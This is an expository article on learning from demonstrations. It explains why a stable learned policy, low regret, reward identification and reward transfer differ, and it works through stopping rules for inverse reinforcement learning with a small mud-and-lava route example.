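# Policy Convergence, Low Regret and Reward Identification in Learning from Demonstrations

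## Background: what is learned from demonstrations, and four claims about it

Learning from demonstrations is a branch of machine learning in which a machine learns a task by observing an expert perform it, instead of maximising a score that a programmer wrote down. It exists largely because the score is hard to write and demonstrating the task is easier. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving as their example. A driver trades off speed, distance from the car in front, choice of lane and many other factors. Abbeel and Ng knew how to drive, but did not believe they could confidently state how much weight each factor should get.

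After enough demonstrations, a machine may settle on a way of acting, and that way of acting may suit the expert very well. Neither fact establishes that the machine has learned what the expert wanted. Whether this matters depends on what the machine will be used for.

### States, actions, rewards and a small example

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which models an agent acting step by step in an environment where the next situation depends only on the current situation and the agent's action. The route example, a small invented case, has all the parts of a Markov decision process.

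An agent must reach a goal across rough ground. It starts at one of two places, A or B. From A it can cross mud or take a detour, and from B it can cross mud or lava. The places are states and the routes are actions. The dynamics are the rules by which actions lead from one state to the next, together with the distribution of starting states. Here every action leads to the goal, where the journey ends, and the agent starts at A 95% of the time and at B 5%. A policy gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. "Detour from A, mud from B" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin at both.

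A reward function assigns a number to what the agent does or where it ends up. In the route example all the rewards are negative. The reward is −2 for the detour, −m for mud (the same from A as from B) and −l for lava. The return of a journey is the sum of its rewards, with each reward multiplied by the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step before it. If the mud took three steps to cross, with a reward of −1 at each step, the return would be −(1 + γ + γ²). With a single negative reward, the discount has no effect and the return equals that reward. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

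In truth m is 4 and l is 10, so an expert does best to take the detour from A and the mud from B. The learner knows the dynamics and the cost of the detour but not m or l. It starts from the belief that m is 1 or 4 with equal chance and that l, independently, is 2 with probability 0.8 and 10 with probability 0.2. That leaves four candidate rewards:

| m | l | Prior probability | Best from A | Best from B |
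|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.4 | mud | mud |
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | mud | mud |
| 4 | 2 | 0.4 | detour | lava |
| 4 | 10 (the truth) | 0.1 | detour | mud |

The example is a simplified variant of a gridworld (a board of squares on which an agent moves) from Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In that gridworld, a learner has to find out how bad mud, water and lava are by watching an expert walk around them.

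### From behaviour back to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a good policy given a reward function, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrated behaviour. The intended reward, written R*, is the unobserved reward function that the expert is assumed to be pursuing.

Early IRL methods returned a single reward. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that a typical problem contains too little information to yield only one answer, and proposed keeping a probability distribution over rewards instead. Bayesian IRL begins with a prior, such as the third column of the table, and updates it with each demonstration. For the update it needs a likelihood: how probable is the expert's action, supposing that some candidate R were the true reward? The standard choice is the Boltzmann model,

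P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b)),

in which the sum runs over all actions b available in state s. Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, with R as the reward. In the route example nothing follows the crossing, so Q* is minus its cost.

The number β measures how close to optimal the expert is. At β = 0 the expert acts at random, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. With two actions whose values differ by one unit, the model expert picks the better one about 73% of the time at β = 1 and about 98% of the time at β = 4. The route example uses β = 1, so its expert makes mistakes fairly often. These mistakes are informative because, under the Boltzmann model, the frequency of a mistake depends on how much value it loses. An imperfect expert's choices therefore give information about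 the size of these losses that a perfect expert's choices would not.

If the expert's policy does not change over time, the likelihoods of separate state-action pairs multiply, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the distribution over rewards after the data D:

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × ∏ P(a | s, R), with the product over all pairs (s, a) in D.

With four candidate rewards, a learner computes four products and rescales them to sum to one. When rewards range over a continuous space, the rescaling constant is hard to compute, so Ramachandran and Amir sampled from the posterior using a random walk that does not require the constant.

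Once a robot has a posterior over rewards, it still needs a way to choose a policy. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024) gave their simulated robots the MAP ("maximum a posteriori") policy, which is optimal for the single most probable reward. This choice is convenient but not in general the best. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the smallest expected loss under the posterior is the optimal policy for the posterior's *mean* reward. They also warned that IRL posteriors typically have several peaks, which makes the highest peak a poor summary. The MAP policy gives no weight to an improbable reward under which a mistake would cause a large loss, and l = 10 is initially such a reward.

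### Regret

The regret of a policy is the return lost by following it instead of an optimal one, under a stated reward and in a stated environment. Write V(π, R) for the expected return of policy π under reward R, averaged over starting states, and V*(R) for the highest expected return that any policy attains. Then

regret(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R).

IRL papers often label this quantity the expected value difference, or EVD. It has an awkward property as a standard of performance. Multiply every reward by ten and the best behaviour stays the same, but the regret of any other policy grows tenfold, so a threshold of "at most 0.5" means nothing until someone fixes the units. Trinh and colleagues therefore divided by the regret of a policy that picks actions uniformly at random:

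nEVD(π, R) = [V*(R) − V(π, R)] / [V*(R) − V(π_rand, R)].

Normalised regret is 0 for an optimal policy and 1 for one as bad as random. Because the units cancel, a user can ask for a regret of 0.1 or 0.3 without knowing the scale of the reward. A policy is near-optimal if its regret, normalised or not, is at most a chosen threshold ε.

A drawback of normalising is that the figure depends on how badly random behaviour does. Where random action is disastrous, a policy can lose a great deal and still have an nEVD of 0.1. Both the normalised and unnormalised versions also average over starting states, so a wrong choice at B enters the regret with a weight of 0.05, however much the agent loses when it starts there.

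The relevant regret is measured under R*, which the learner never observes. The learner can compute the regret under each candidate reward, but its conclusions about the true regret depend on its posterior over those candidates.

### Four claims and how they are related

Someone who has watched a machine learn from demonstrations might claim any of the following.

1. The policy has stopped changing: further demonstrations arrive and the learned policy stays the same.
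2. The policy has low regret here, meaning under R* and with the dynamics of the demonstrations.
3. The learner has identified the reward. It has narrowed the possible rewards to R*, or to a stated class of rewards equivalent to R*.
4. The learned reward transfers: a policy computed from it for other dynamics has low regret under R* there too.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the claim about transfer precise. A learned reward is ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if, for every member of the set, the optimal policy for the learned reward has regret of at most ε under the expert's reward. A claim that a reward transfers can therefore be checked only if the set of dynamics is specified.

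A stable policy is the only item on the list that a learner can observe directly, and it implies none of the others. Trinh and colleagues note that a policy may stay the same merely because consecutive demonstrations convey very similar information. Low regret does not require stability either, since a learner can alternate between two policies that are both within ε of optimal. Their stopping rule therefore does not require the policy to stabilize.

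Identification implies low regret if every reward the learner has not ruled out has the same optimal policies as R* in the given environment, and the learner computes an optimal policy for the reward it picks. Stability also follows if the learner breaks ties between equally good actions the same way each time. With finite data, the learner only gets close to the right class of rewards, and whether this guarantees low regret depends on how closeness is measured. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) constructs a family of distances between rewards for which a small distance guarantees a small worst-case regret. Euclidean distance between rewards written as lists of numbers gives no such guarantee, because two rewards can be close by that measure and still favour very different behaviour.

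The converse fails: low regret does not imply identification. If m were 1, crossing mud would be the best choice everywhere whether l was 2 or 10, and a flawless policy would leave the price of lava open. Even complete knowledge of the expert's policy need not settle the reward. Consider an expert who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness in the choice of action, an assumption that theorists call entropy regularisation. With the bonus in suitable units, the logarithm of such an expert's probability of taking action a in state s equals Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q and V are the values of the action and of the state with the bonus counted in. Now pick any function V at all. The reward

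r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × (expected V at the next state)

produces precisely the policy π, so there are as many candidate rewards as there are functions V. To get from policy to reward one has to add an assumption that selects a single V. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a normalisation condition, under which each policy corresponds to exactly one reward, and derives from this a bound on regret in a new task. The derivation is sound, but the uniqueness comes from the condition and not from the demonstrations. If the expert's real reward violates the condition, the one reward that the method recovers is the wrong one.

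Transfer requires more than low regret in the original environment, as a two-state example in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour shows. The expert wants to be in state 1. In the first environment, the next state is state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does, so the expert chooses evenly between the actions. A learner that adopted the opposite of the expert's reward would also choose evenly and have zero regret. In a second environment, one action keeps the agent in state 1 and the other takes it out, and the policy computed from the reversed reward favours leaving.

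Identifying the reward is enough for transfer if the class of experts is narrow enough. For experts with entropy regularisation (or something mathematically similar), Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite their own earlier proof that identifying the reward up to an added constant is both necessary and sufficient for exact transfer to any full-dimensional set of dynamics, meaning one that includes small variations in every direction around some starting point. Demonstrations in one environment generally do not identify the reward this precisely. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that demonstrations under fixed dynamics identify only the components of the reward that affect behaviour under those dynamics, and that two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough to remove the ambiguity.

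Conversely, by the necessity half of that result, exact transfer across a full-dimensional set means that the learner has identified the reward up to a constant. Transfer to two or three particular environments does not imply this, and it implies low regret in the original environment only if that environment is one of them.

### What someone wants the reward for

The gap between low regret and identification is harmless for some purposes but makes others unachievable. In an early paper, *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) proposed using IRL both to acquire skilled behaviour and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising.

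Abbeel and Ng studied the first use, called apprenticeship learning, and showed that the learner does not need to know the true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, R*(s) = w · φ(s), with unknown weights w. The expected return of a policy is then w · μ(π), where μ(π) is the vector of discounted feature totals that the policy accumulates on average. If the learner finds a policy whose vector lies within ε of the expert's, the two policies' expected returns differ by at most ε for every w of length at most 1. In the route example, the features would be crossings of mud, detour and lava. An apprentice that makes each kind of crossing as often as the expert gets the same expected return, even if it doesn't know the weights.

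At each step, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm guesses a reward by finding the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes an optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats until the margin falls to ε. A suitable mixture of the collected policies then comes within ε of the expert. The algorithm uses the guessed rewards only to find these policies, and Abbeel and Ng said explicitly that it does not necessarily recover the underlying reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teaches that matching the expert's feature totals suffices for comparable performance even when the recovered reward differs from the true one.

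The guarantee covers only the environment of the demonstrations, and it compares the apprentice with the expert, not with an optimal policy. It is therefore weak when the expert makes serious mistakes. Bajgar and colleagues observe that an apprentice that learns from a Boltzmann expert through a posterior over rewards can do better than the expert, because it need not copy the expert's mistakes.

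They separate two objectives a learner may have. Under the reward-learning objective, it tries to make the posterior over rewards as concentrated as possible. Under the apprenticeship-learning objective, it tries to produce a policy that performs well, which in the strict version means a return within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. In one of their illustrations, an action is worth either 5 or 7, with equal probability, and the only alternative is worth 1. An apprentice has nothing left to learn in that state because the first action is better either way, while a reward learner still has to find out whether it is worth 5 or 7.

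How often the two objectives diverge in practice seems to depend on the environment. In gridworld experiments by Bajgar and colleagues, they diverged when the agent could start in only two of a hundred squares, but not when it could start anywhere on a smaller board. The experts on the smaller board were also noisier, so the starting squares may not fully explain the difference. The direction of the difference makes sense, though, because an agent with two starting squares can ignore most of the board if it only needs to act well, but not if it needs to learn the reward.

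Preference inference is the clearest example of the second use. Ramachandran and Amir had in mind models of animal learning and of poker opponents, where the reward is interesting in itself. A more recent case is *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), a framework for finding out what objective a large language model has acquired. Its first stage recovers a posterior over rewards so that an auditor can see how much ambiguity remains. The auditor already has the model, so a policy that imitates it well would be of little use. Theorists who want the reward treat the policy as an intermediate product. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes its estimate of the expert's policy as a "stepping stone" and has to track how errors in that estimate carry over into the reward.

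Skalse and Abate, who mainly consider preference inference, make the same distinction. They say that matching the inferred preferences to the demonstrator's intentions is not fundamentally important for imitation but is crucial for understanding a person's motives. They also give a test that works for any purpose. Let f(R) be the behaviour that a reward R produces, and g(R) whatever one wants to compute from R. Ambiguity about the reward given the behaviour is tolerable if any two rewards with the same f also have the same g.

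If the purpose is to find an optimal policy for the environment of the demonstrations, the test succeeds given unlimited data from a Boltzmann-rational expert with a known β, because every reward that fits the data ranks all policies in that environment as R* does. If the purpose is to find the reward function itself, the test fails whenever more than one reward fits. Other purposes fall between these two. For example, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ask whether a reward learned from a car in one city could be used to train another car in a different city. An engineer doing this would accept the wrong reward if it produced the right driving. But the new city has different dynamics, and Skalse and Abate prove that when rewards may depend on the next state as well as the current state and action, any change in the transition rules makes the test fail.

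## Stopping when the policy no longer changes

The check on a learner that takes the least computation is whether its policy still changes as demonstrations come in. Trinh and colleagues used such a check, called "convergence", as an experimental baseline for their own method. The user chooses a whole number p, called the patience. The demonstrations count as sufficient once the learner's MAP policy has stayed the same over p consecutive demonstrations.

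### The patience rule and where it comes from

In practice the rule amounts to a counter.

1. The expert gives one demonstration. In the gridworld and driving simulations of Trinh and colleagues, this was a single randomly chosen state together with an optimal action there.
2. The learner updates its posterior and computes the new MAP policy.
3. The learner compares this policy with its previous one. If the two agree in every state, the counter goes up by one. If they differ anywhere, it returns to zero.
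4. The learner stops when the counter reaches p, and otherwise asks for another demonstration.

Trinh and colleagues tried values of p from one to five. They had adapted the rule from supervised learning, where *Hitting the Target* (Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues, 2021) compared thirteen ways of deciding when to stop active learning. Active learning trains a classifier on a few labelled examples, selects the unlabelled examples expected to improve it most, has a person label them, and retrains the classifier. Labels cost money, and measuring the classifier's accuracy directly to decide when to stop would take a separate set of labelled examples, which is the expense that active learning is meant to avoid.

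*Stopping Criterion for Active Learning Based on Error Stability* (2021) sorts the usual stopping rules into those based on estimated accuracy, on the classifier's confidence and on its stability. The patience rule is a stability rule. Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker (2014) describe an early stability rule, the "stabilizing predictions" method from 2009, in *A Method for Stopping Active Learning Based on Stabilizing Predictions*. They set aside 2,000 examples, called the stop set, which need no labels. Each newly trained classifier predicts labels for the whole stop set, and the method compares these predictions with the previous classifier's.

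Simple percentage agreement would be misleading here. If 95% of emails are genuine, two filters that each mark a random 5% as spam will agree on about 90% of emails without having learned anything. Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker therefore used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e),

where A_o is the observed rate of agreement and A_e the rate expected by chance. Learning stops when kappa, averaged over the last three pairs of successive classifiers, exceeds 0.99. *Impact of Stop Sets on Stopping Active Learning for Text Classification* (2022) describes the stop set as an important part of the method, and it is easy to see why: agreement on unrepresentative examples could hide changes elsewhere.

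The method works well for classifiers. Across eleven text tasks, it stopped after an average of 2,152 labels, compared with 28,509 for the full training data. The average F-measure, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall, was 81.7 with early stopping and 81.3 with all the data. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues later found that, for one common type of classifier, agreement between successive models had a correlation of 0.85 with accuracy, higher than the signal used by any other stopping rule they tested. The rule was less reliable with a small neural network, and on one dataset it failed to stop.

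Agreement guarantees less than this record suggests. Bloodgood and Grothendieck (2015), in *Analysis of Stopping Active Learning based on Stabilizing Predictions*, proved that if kappa between two successive classifiers exceeds T, their F-measures on the stop set differ by at most 4(1 − T)/T. At T = 0.99, this is about 0.04. The bound limits how much performance changes from one classifier to the next, but both could still perform badly. Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker had acknowledged this: "We won't know if the predictions are correct or not". Similarly, under the patience rule, a policy that has not changed has the same regret as before under every reward, but that regret could be anything.

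Stability may go along with accuracy so often in text classification partly because the stopping rule there is a much harder test than the similar rule in the simulated gridworlds. Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker requested labels for the examples closest to the classifier's decision boundary, where its predictions were least certain. They added these labels in batches of 20 or 200, depending on the dataset, so three comparisons with little change meant that 60 or 600 hard examples had barely changed the classifier. In the gridworlds, a patience of three meant that three randomly chosen states had not changed the policy.

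The number p also doesn't correspond to any level of performance, since a patience of five is the same whether the unexplored action leads to mud or to lava. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues make a similar complaint about the rules they compared, which all have a setting that controls how early they stop but no obvious way to choose it. They suggest adding up the cost of the labels and the cost of the mistakes over the classifier's working life. For screening mammograms, where they put a mistake at $10,742 and a label at $13.60, the best rules included two that tend to stop late. For a mailing campaign, at $20 a mistake and $1 a label, the stability rules did better.

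### The convergence objection

Trinh and colleagues object that a converged policy will not necessarily generalise well to the expert's true intended reward, since convergence "may just mean that consecutive demonstrations convey very similar information." Their objection does not imply that stable policies are usually bad.

They also describe two kinds of demonstration that convey little. A demonstration may be redundant, because the expert has already given it, or unhelpful, because it would fit many different environments and so does not reveal which objectives or obstacles are present in this one. Both kinds can be optimal behaviour, and both can occur without any error in the learner's updates.

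The route example lets us quantify the objection. Suppose every demonstration happens to start at A and the expert takes the detour each time. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, an expert with a mud penalty of m = 4 takes the detour with probability 1/(1 + e^−2), about 0.88. An expert with m = 1 takes it with probability 1/(1 + e), about 0.27. Each observed detour therefore multiplies the odds of m = 4 against m = 1 by 0.88/0.27, or about 3.3.

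The lava penalty l does not affect either probability, because no route from A crosses lava. The expert's choice at A is equally probable whether l is 2 or 10, so the likelihood ratio between the two values is exactly 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 however many choices at A are observed.

| m | l | Before any demonstration | After 1 detour | After 3 detours | After 6 detours |
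|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.400 | 0.187 | 0.022 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.047 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.400 | 0.613 | 0.778 | 0.799 |
| 4 | 10 (the truth) | 0.100 | 0.153 | 0.194 | 0.200 |

After the first detour, the most probable reward is m = 4, l = 2, and the MAP policy is to take the detour from A and the lava from B. The next five demonstrations do not change this policy, so a learner with a patience of five stops after the sixth. More demonstrations from A would never change it. But the policy is wrong at B, where it sends the agent across the lava for a penalty of 10 instead of across the mud for a penalty of 4.

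The expert in this example sometimes makes mistakes, crossing the mud from A about 12% of the time. Each such mistake divides the odds of m = 4 by about 6. If one came right after the first detour, it would change the MAP policy and reset the counter to zero, so the learner would take longer to stop. The odds on l would stay the same, because neither a mistake nor a correct choice at A gives any information about lava.

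During these six demonstrations, the learner does learn the penalty for mud. The posterior sharpens and the policy settles, as they do when learning succeeds. But the posterior still assigns a probability of 0.2 to a reward under which the policy makes a high-regret mistake. The patience rule doesn't take this probability into account because it depends only on the MAP policy.

### When a stable policy is evidence

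It would be going too far to conclude that stability never means anything. Let "wrong" stand for the current policy being suboptimal under R*, and "stable" for its surviving the next p demonstrations. Bayes' rule gives

odds(wrong | stable) = odds(wrong) × P(stable | wrong) / P(stable | right).

How strongly stability suggests that the policy is right depends on the last fraction. If a wrong policy would have been as likely as a right one to stay unchanged under these demonstrations, the fraction is 1 and stability is no evidence, as happens when the expert always starts at A. If the demonstrations would almost certainly have changed a wrong policy, the fraction is close to 0 and stability is strong evidence.

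Now suppose that each demonstration independently starts where the agent would start, at A with probability 0.95 and at B with probability 0.05. By this point the learner is nearly certain that m is 4, but a single demonstration at B can change which value of l it thinks more likely. From B, the expert takes the mud with probability 0.998 if l is 10, but only 0.12 if l is 2. Seeing the expert take the mud therefore multiplies the odds of l = 10 by about 8.4, which raises its probability from 0.2 to about 0.68. The MAP policy switches from lava to mud, and the counter returns to zero.

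Getting a demonstration at B is difficult. The probability that five demonstrations all miss it is 0.95^5, or about 0.77. It takes 59 demonstrations to bring the chance of missing B below 5%.

Suppose a supervisor knows how the starting places arise and is told that the policy has been stable, but never sees the demonstrations. The supervisor begins with a probability of 0.2 that l is 10 and the policy is therefore wrong. Putting these figures into the formula lowers that probability to about 0.17 after five demonstrations with no change in the policy, and to about 0.014 after 59. Both results allow for the chance that the expert makes a mistake at B and so changes a right policy. Stability is therefore evidence that the policy is right, roughly in proportion to the chance that the demonstrations would have changed a wrong one. Over five demonstrations that chance is 23%, and the odds that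 the policy is wrong fall by about a fifth.

Unlike the supervisor, the learner observes where each demonstration started. If all 59 happened to start at A, the learner's probability for l = 10 would still be 0.2, and it would be right to ignore how long its policy had been stable. The policy's stability adds no information to a full posterior, so it is useful mainly to people who cannot inspect the posterior or do not trust the model that produced it.

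A wrong policy can also persist because the learner's prior strongly favors it. Suppose the prior probability of l = 10 had been 0.01 instead of 0.2. Then l = 2 would still be the more probable value after two demonstrations of mud at B, and the policy would change only after a third. The chance of at least three starts at B in five demonstrations is about one in a thousand. With a patience of five, an unchanged policy would then indicate little except a strong prior.

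Simulated learners like those of Trinh and colleagues receive more varied evidence than a learner confined to A, because their demonstrations come from states drawn uniformly at random. Even so, on a board of 25 squares, five such draws have a 0.82 probability of missing any particular square. This figure overstates the risk when squares share features, because a demonstration on one muddy square also gives evidence about the others, but it is about right for a feature that matters on only one square.

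Human teachers do not choose states at random. If a teacher watched the learner's current policy and deliberately demonstrated wherever it went wrong, stability would be far more informative, since even one demonstration that left the policy unchanged would suggest that nothing was left to correct. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) describes a learner that makes a similar inference. In one of the paper's examples, a single demonstration is consistent with several policies, and standard Bayesian IRL gives them all the same likelihood. The modified learner assumes that the teacher chose an informative demonstration, so it favours the policy that this demonstration would teach best. But if the teacher always starts from state A because it is nearest the door, the starting state carries no such information, and a learner that assumes it does will become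 confident without good reason.

### Redundant demonstrations as geometry

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, one can draw a picture of what a demonstration adds. Brown and Niekum, building on the early work of Ng and Russell, start from an expert who makes no mistakes. Write μ(s, a) for the discounted feature totals that the expert accumulates on average after taking action a in state s and following the optimal policy from then on. If the expert takes a in s, then a must be at least as good as every alternative b, which means that

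w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0 for every action b.

Each inequality restricts the weights w to one side of a flat boundary, a region called a half-space. The rewards consistent with a set of demonstrations are those whose weights lie in all the half-spaces. A demonstration is redundant if its half-spaces rule out no weights that the earlier ones allowed.

In the route example the detour has a known cost of 2, so each candidate reward can be plotted as a point with m on the horizontal axis and l on the vertical axis. Taking the detour from A means that mud costs at least as much as the detour, m ≥ 2, which rules out every point to the left of the vertical line m = 2. The candidates (4, 2) and (4, 10) both lie to the right of this line, and repeating the demonstration gives the same constraint, so it cannot separate them. Taking the mud from B means that lava costs at least as much as mud, l ≥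 m. This rules out every point below the diagonal l = m, including (4, 2), and leaves the true reward, (4, 10), as the only one of the four candidates.

A demonstration can be redundant even if it starts from a state where the expert has never demonstrated before. Consider a third place, C, from which the agent can either take a detour with a penalty of 2 or cross the lava. An expert who takes the detour shows that l ≥ 2. If the learner has already seen the demonstrations from A and B, it knows that l ≥ m and m ≥ 2, so the demonstration from C adds nothing. It would have been informative if it had come first. The number of different states the expert has visited is therefore a poor measure of how much the learner knows.

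Brown and Niekum illustrate the opposite case with a board of six squares, some white and some grey. A demonstration from one square shows that neither colour has a positive reward and that grey is no better than white, but the two could still be equally bad. A demonstration from the top right square would have narrowed the possible rewards exactly as much as knowing the expert's entire policy. The learner's policy would be stable whether it saw the less informative demonstration repeatedly or the more informative one once, followed by any others.

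The problem with the patience rule is that the sequence of learned policies alone doesn't reveal why new demonstrations have stopped shrinking the region of possible rewards. The learner may already have every constraint that the expert's policy implies, or the expert may keep presenting the same few constraints. In the first case, stability is harmless because the expert's policy is the optimal policy for every remaining reward, ties aside. In the second, the remaining region may contain rewards that call for quite different behaviour.

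A stopping rule based on a finer signal than the policy can have the same problem. Brown and Niekum tested an earlier method, due to Cakmak and Lopes, which picks demonstrations to shrink the volume of the region of possible weights. They ran it until it could find no demonstration that reduced its estimate of the volume. On 20 random boards with eight features, it stopped after an average of between five and eight state-action pairs, depending on how many random points it used to estimate the volume. The resulting policies chose a wrong action in 19% to 31% of states. A method that used the constraints directly needed about 17 pairs, and its policies were wrong in fewer than 1% of states. The volume estimate stopped falling partly because volumes in many dimensions are hard to estimate. Volume is also a flawed measure because, if an expert shows two equally good actions in the same state,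 the two resulting constraints leave only a flat slice of the space, which has zero volume however many different rewards it contains.

The half-space picture assumes an expert who never makes mistakes. A Boltzmann expert sometimes does, so a demonstration makes the rewards outside its half-space less probable but doesn't rule them out. Repeating the detour from A therefore still adds a little information, because each repetition makes m = 4 more probable. The gain shrinks quickly, and the sixth detour only raises that probability from 0.997 to 0.999. None of the six changes the probability that the lava penalty l is 10, which agrees with the half-space picture.

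### A learner stuck in jail

Letting the learner choose where the expert starts may avoid redundant demonstrations, depending on how the learner chooses. Bajgar and colleagues describe a case in which a reasonable-looking rule led the learner to request the same useless demonstration forever.

The rule, which Kweon and colleagues proposed in 2023, is based on action entropy. For each state, the learner predicts from its posterior which action the expert would take and computes the entropy of that prediction, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the actions. It then requests a demonstration from the starting state where it expects the highest total entropy along the expert's path. The rule aims to collect demonstrations in states where the learner cannot predict what the expert will do.

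Bajgar and colleagues use a gridworld of mud, water and lava with a "jail" in one corner. The jail is a state with a negative reward that the agent cannot leave. Every action there has the same result, so a Boltzmann expert picks among them uniformly at random. The learner's prediction in jail has the highest possible entropy, so the rule selects the jail.

The expert then demonstrates some random actions in jail. These are equally probable whatever the rewards for mud, water and lava are, so the likelihood ratio between any two candidate rewards is exactly 1, as it was for lava in the demonstrations from A. The posterior therefore does not change, and neither do the entropies, so the rule selects the jail again. In the experiments, the rule always selected the jail and its queries provided no useful information, while two rules that Bajgar and colleagues designed to measure expected information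 gain found an optimal policy within ten queries in all 16 runs.

An expert's action may be hard to predict because the learner does not know the reward or because the expert is indifferent between actions. Observing the action helps only in the first case, and the mistake was to treat both cases alike. The jail is an extreme example of indifference, but milder ones occur without a jail. On a board of 64 squares with random rewards, the entropy rule stopped making significant progress after about 50 queries because it kept returning to squares where several actions were almost equally good.

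Combining this query rule with a patience rule would be even worse. The posterior in jail never changes, so the MAP policy never changes either, and the counter reaches p after p queries. The learner would then stop, having learned nothing from the demonstrations. Queries can make stability more informative, as they seem to do for text classifiers, but only if the answers can change the posterior.

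### Settling on the right answer without knowing it

The stable policies discussed so far have mostly been wrong. If the learner does reach the right policy, or even the right reward, and never leaves it, can it determine that it is right?

E. Mark Gold studied this situation in 1967, in a model of language learning. A teacher picks one language from a known collection and presents its sentences one at a time, in any order, as long as every sentence eventually appears. After each sentence, the learner guesses which language it is. Gold said that a learner identifies the language "in the limit" if, from some point onward, its guesses are all the same and all correct. The learner need not know when it has reached that point.

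A simple example shows how a learner can settle on the right answer without being able to tell that it has. Let the possible languages be the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, with numbers in place of sentences. The learner guesses the smallest set containing every number it has seen. If the true set is {1, …, 7}, the number 7 must eventually appear, and from then on the guess is right and never changes. But the learner can never rule out that the next number will be 8. Even after a thousand numbers without an 8, its guess would be the same whether the true set ended at 7 or the teacher was holding back the 8.

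No learner can identify every set in the collection if it also contains the set of all whole numbers. The teacher can present 1 until the learner guesses {1}, then 2 until it guesses {1, 2}, and so on. A learner that can identify every finite set must keep changing its guess, so it never settles on the infinite set whose members the teacher is presenting. Gold used this kind of reasoning to show that even fairly simple families of languages, such as the regular languages, cannot be identified from examples of correct sentences alone. Much richer families can be identified if the teacher also says which strings do *not* belong to the language.

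*Language Identification in the Limit*, a set of lecture notes on Gold's model, compares the learner to a scientist. The teacher never tells the learner that a guess is correct, just as no observation definitely confirms a scientific hypothesis. Scientists can hope to reach a hypothesis that no later observation will force them to give up, but they get no signal when they have reached it.

Unlike Gold's sentences, a demonstration also provides evidence about the actions the expert passed over, but the point about stopping still applies. In the route example with independent starts, the expert eventually demonstrates at B often enough for the posterior to concentrate on the true reward, and the learner identifies it in the limit. If the expert always starts at A, the learner settles permanently on the wrong reward. After six detours from A, the two learners have the same data, posterior and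 policy.

A patience rule is meant to supply the missing announcement, but in Gold's setting no value of p makes it reliable, because the teacher can always repeat familiar numbers p times before presenting the first 8. Random presentation helps but does not remove the problem. If the teacher draws numbers uniformly from {1, …, n}, each draw has a 1/n chance of being the largest number, so the patience needed grows with n, which is what the learner is trying to find out. In the route example, the 59 demonstrations needed for a 95% chance of seeing B could be calculated only because the description of the environment gave B's frequency as 5%. The learner could not have inferred that frequency from its policy staying the same.

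## Stopping when a bound on regret is low enough

Trinh and colleagues proposed a stopping rule based on regret instead of patience. The user chooses the largest normalised regret ε that would be acceptable, and the learner stops once

P(nEVD(π, R*) ≤ ε | D) ≥ α,

where π is its current policy, D is the set of demonstrations so far and α is a confidence level, usually 0.95.

The learner's regret depends on which candidate reward is correct, so the posterior over rewards gives a probability distribution over regret. The learner compares ε with this distribution's α-value-at-risk, a finance term for the smallest number that the regret stays at or below with probability at least α. At α = 0.95, this is the 95% quantile.

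Brown and Niekum (2017) had already defined "demonstration sufficiency" as a safety problem in *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration*. In their example, an expert keeps showing a hospital robot how to lift patients out of bed until the robot is confident enough in its lifting. The 2024 paper by Trinh and colleagues, first posted in November 2022, normalised the regret and compared the rule with other ways of stopping.

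### From posterior samples to a decision

Each round of the procedure goes as follows.

1. The expert gives one demonstration and the learner updates its posterior.
2. The learner finds the MAP reward and computes the optimal policy for it.
3. It samples N rewards from the posterior by a random walk.
4. Under each sampled reward it computes the return of the best policy, of the MAP policy and of a uniformly random policy. These three numbers give the MAP policy's nEVD under that reward.
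5. It sorts the N values of nEVD and reads off the one at rank j.
6. If that value is at most ε, the learner stops. Otherwise it asks for another demonstration.

The method takes a lot of computation because the learner has to solve the whole decision problem again for every reward it samples. Trinh and colleagues list this as one of the method's limitations.

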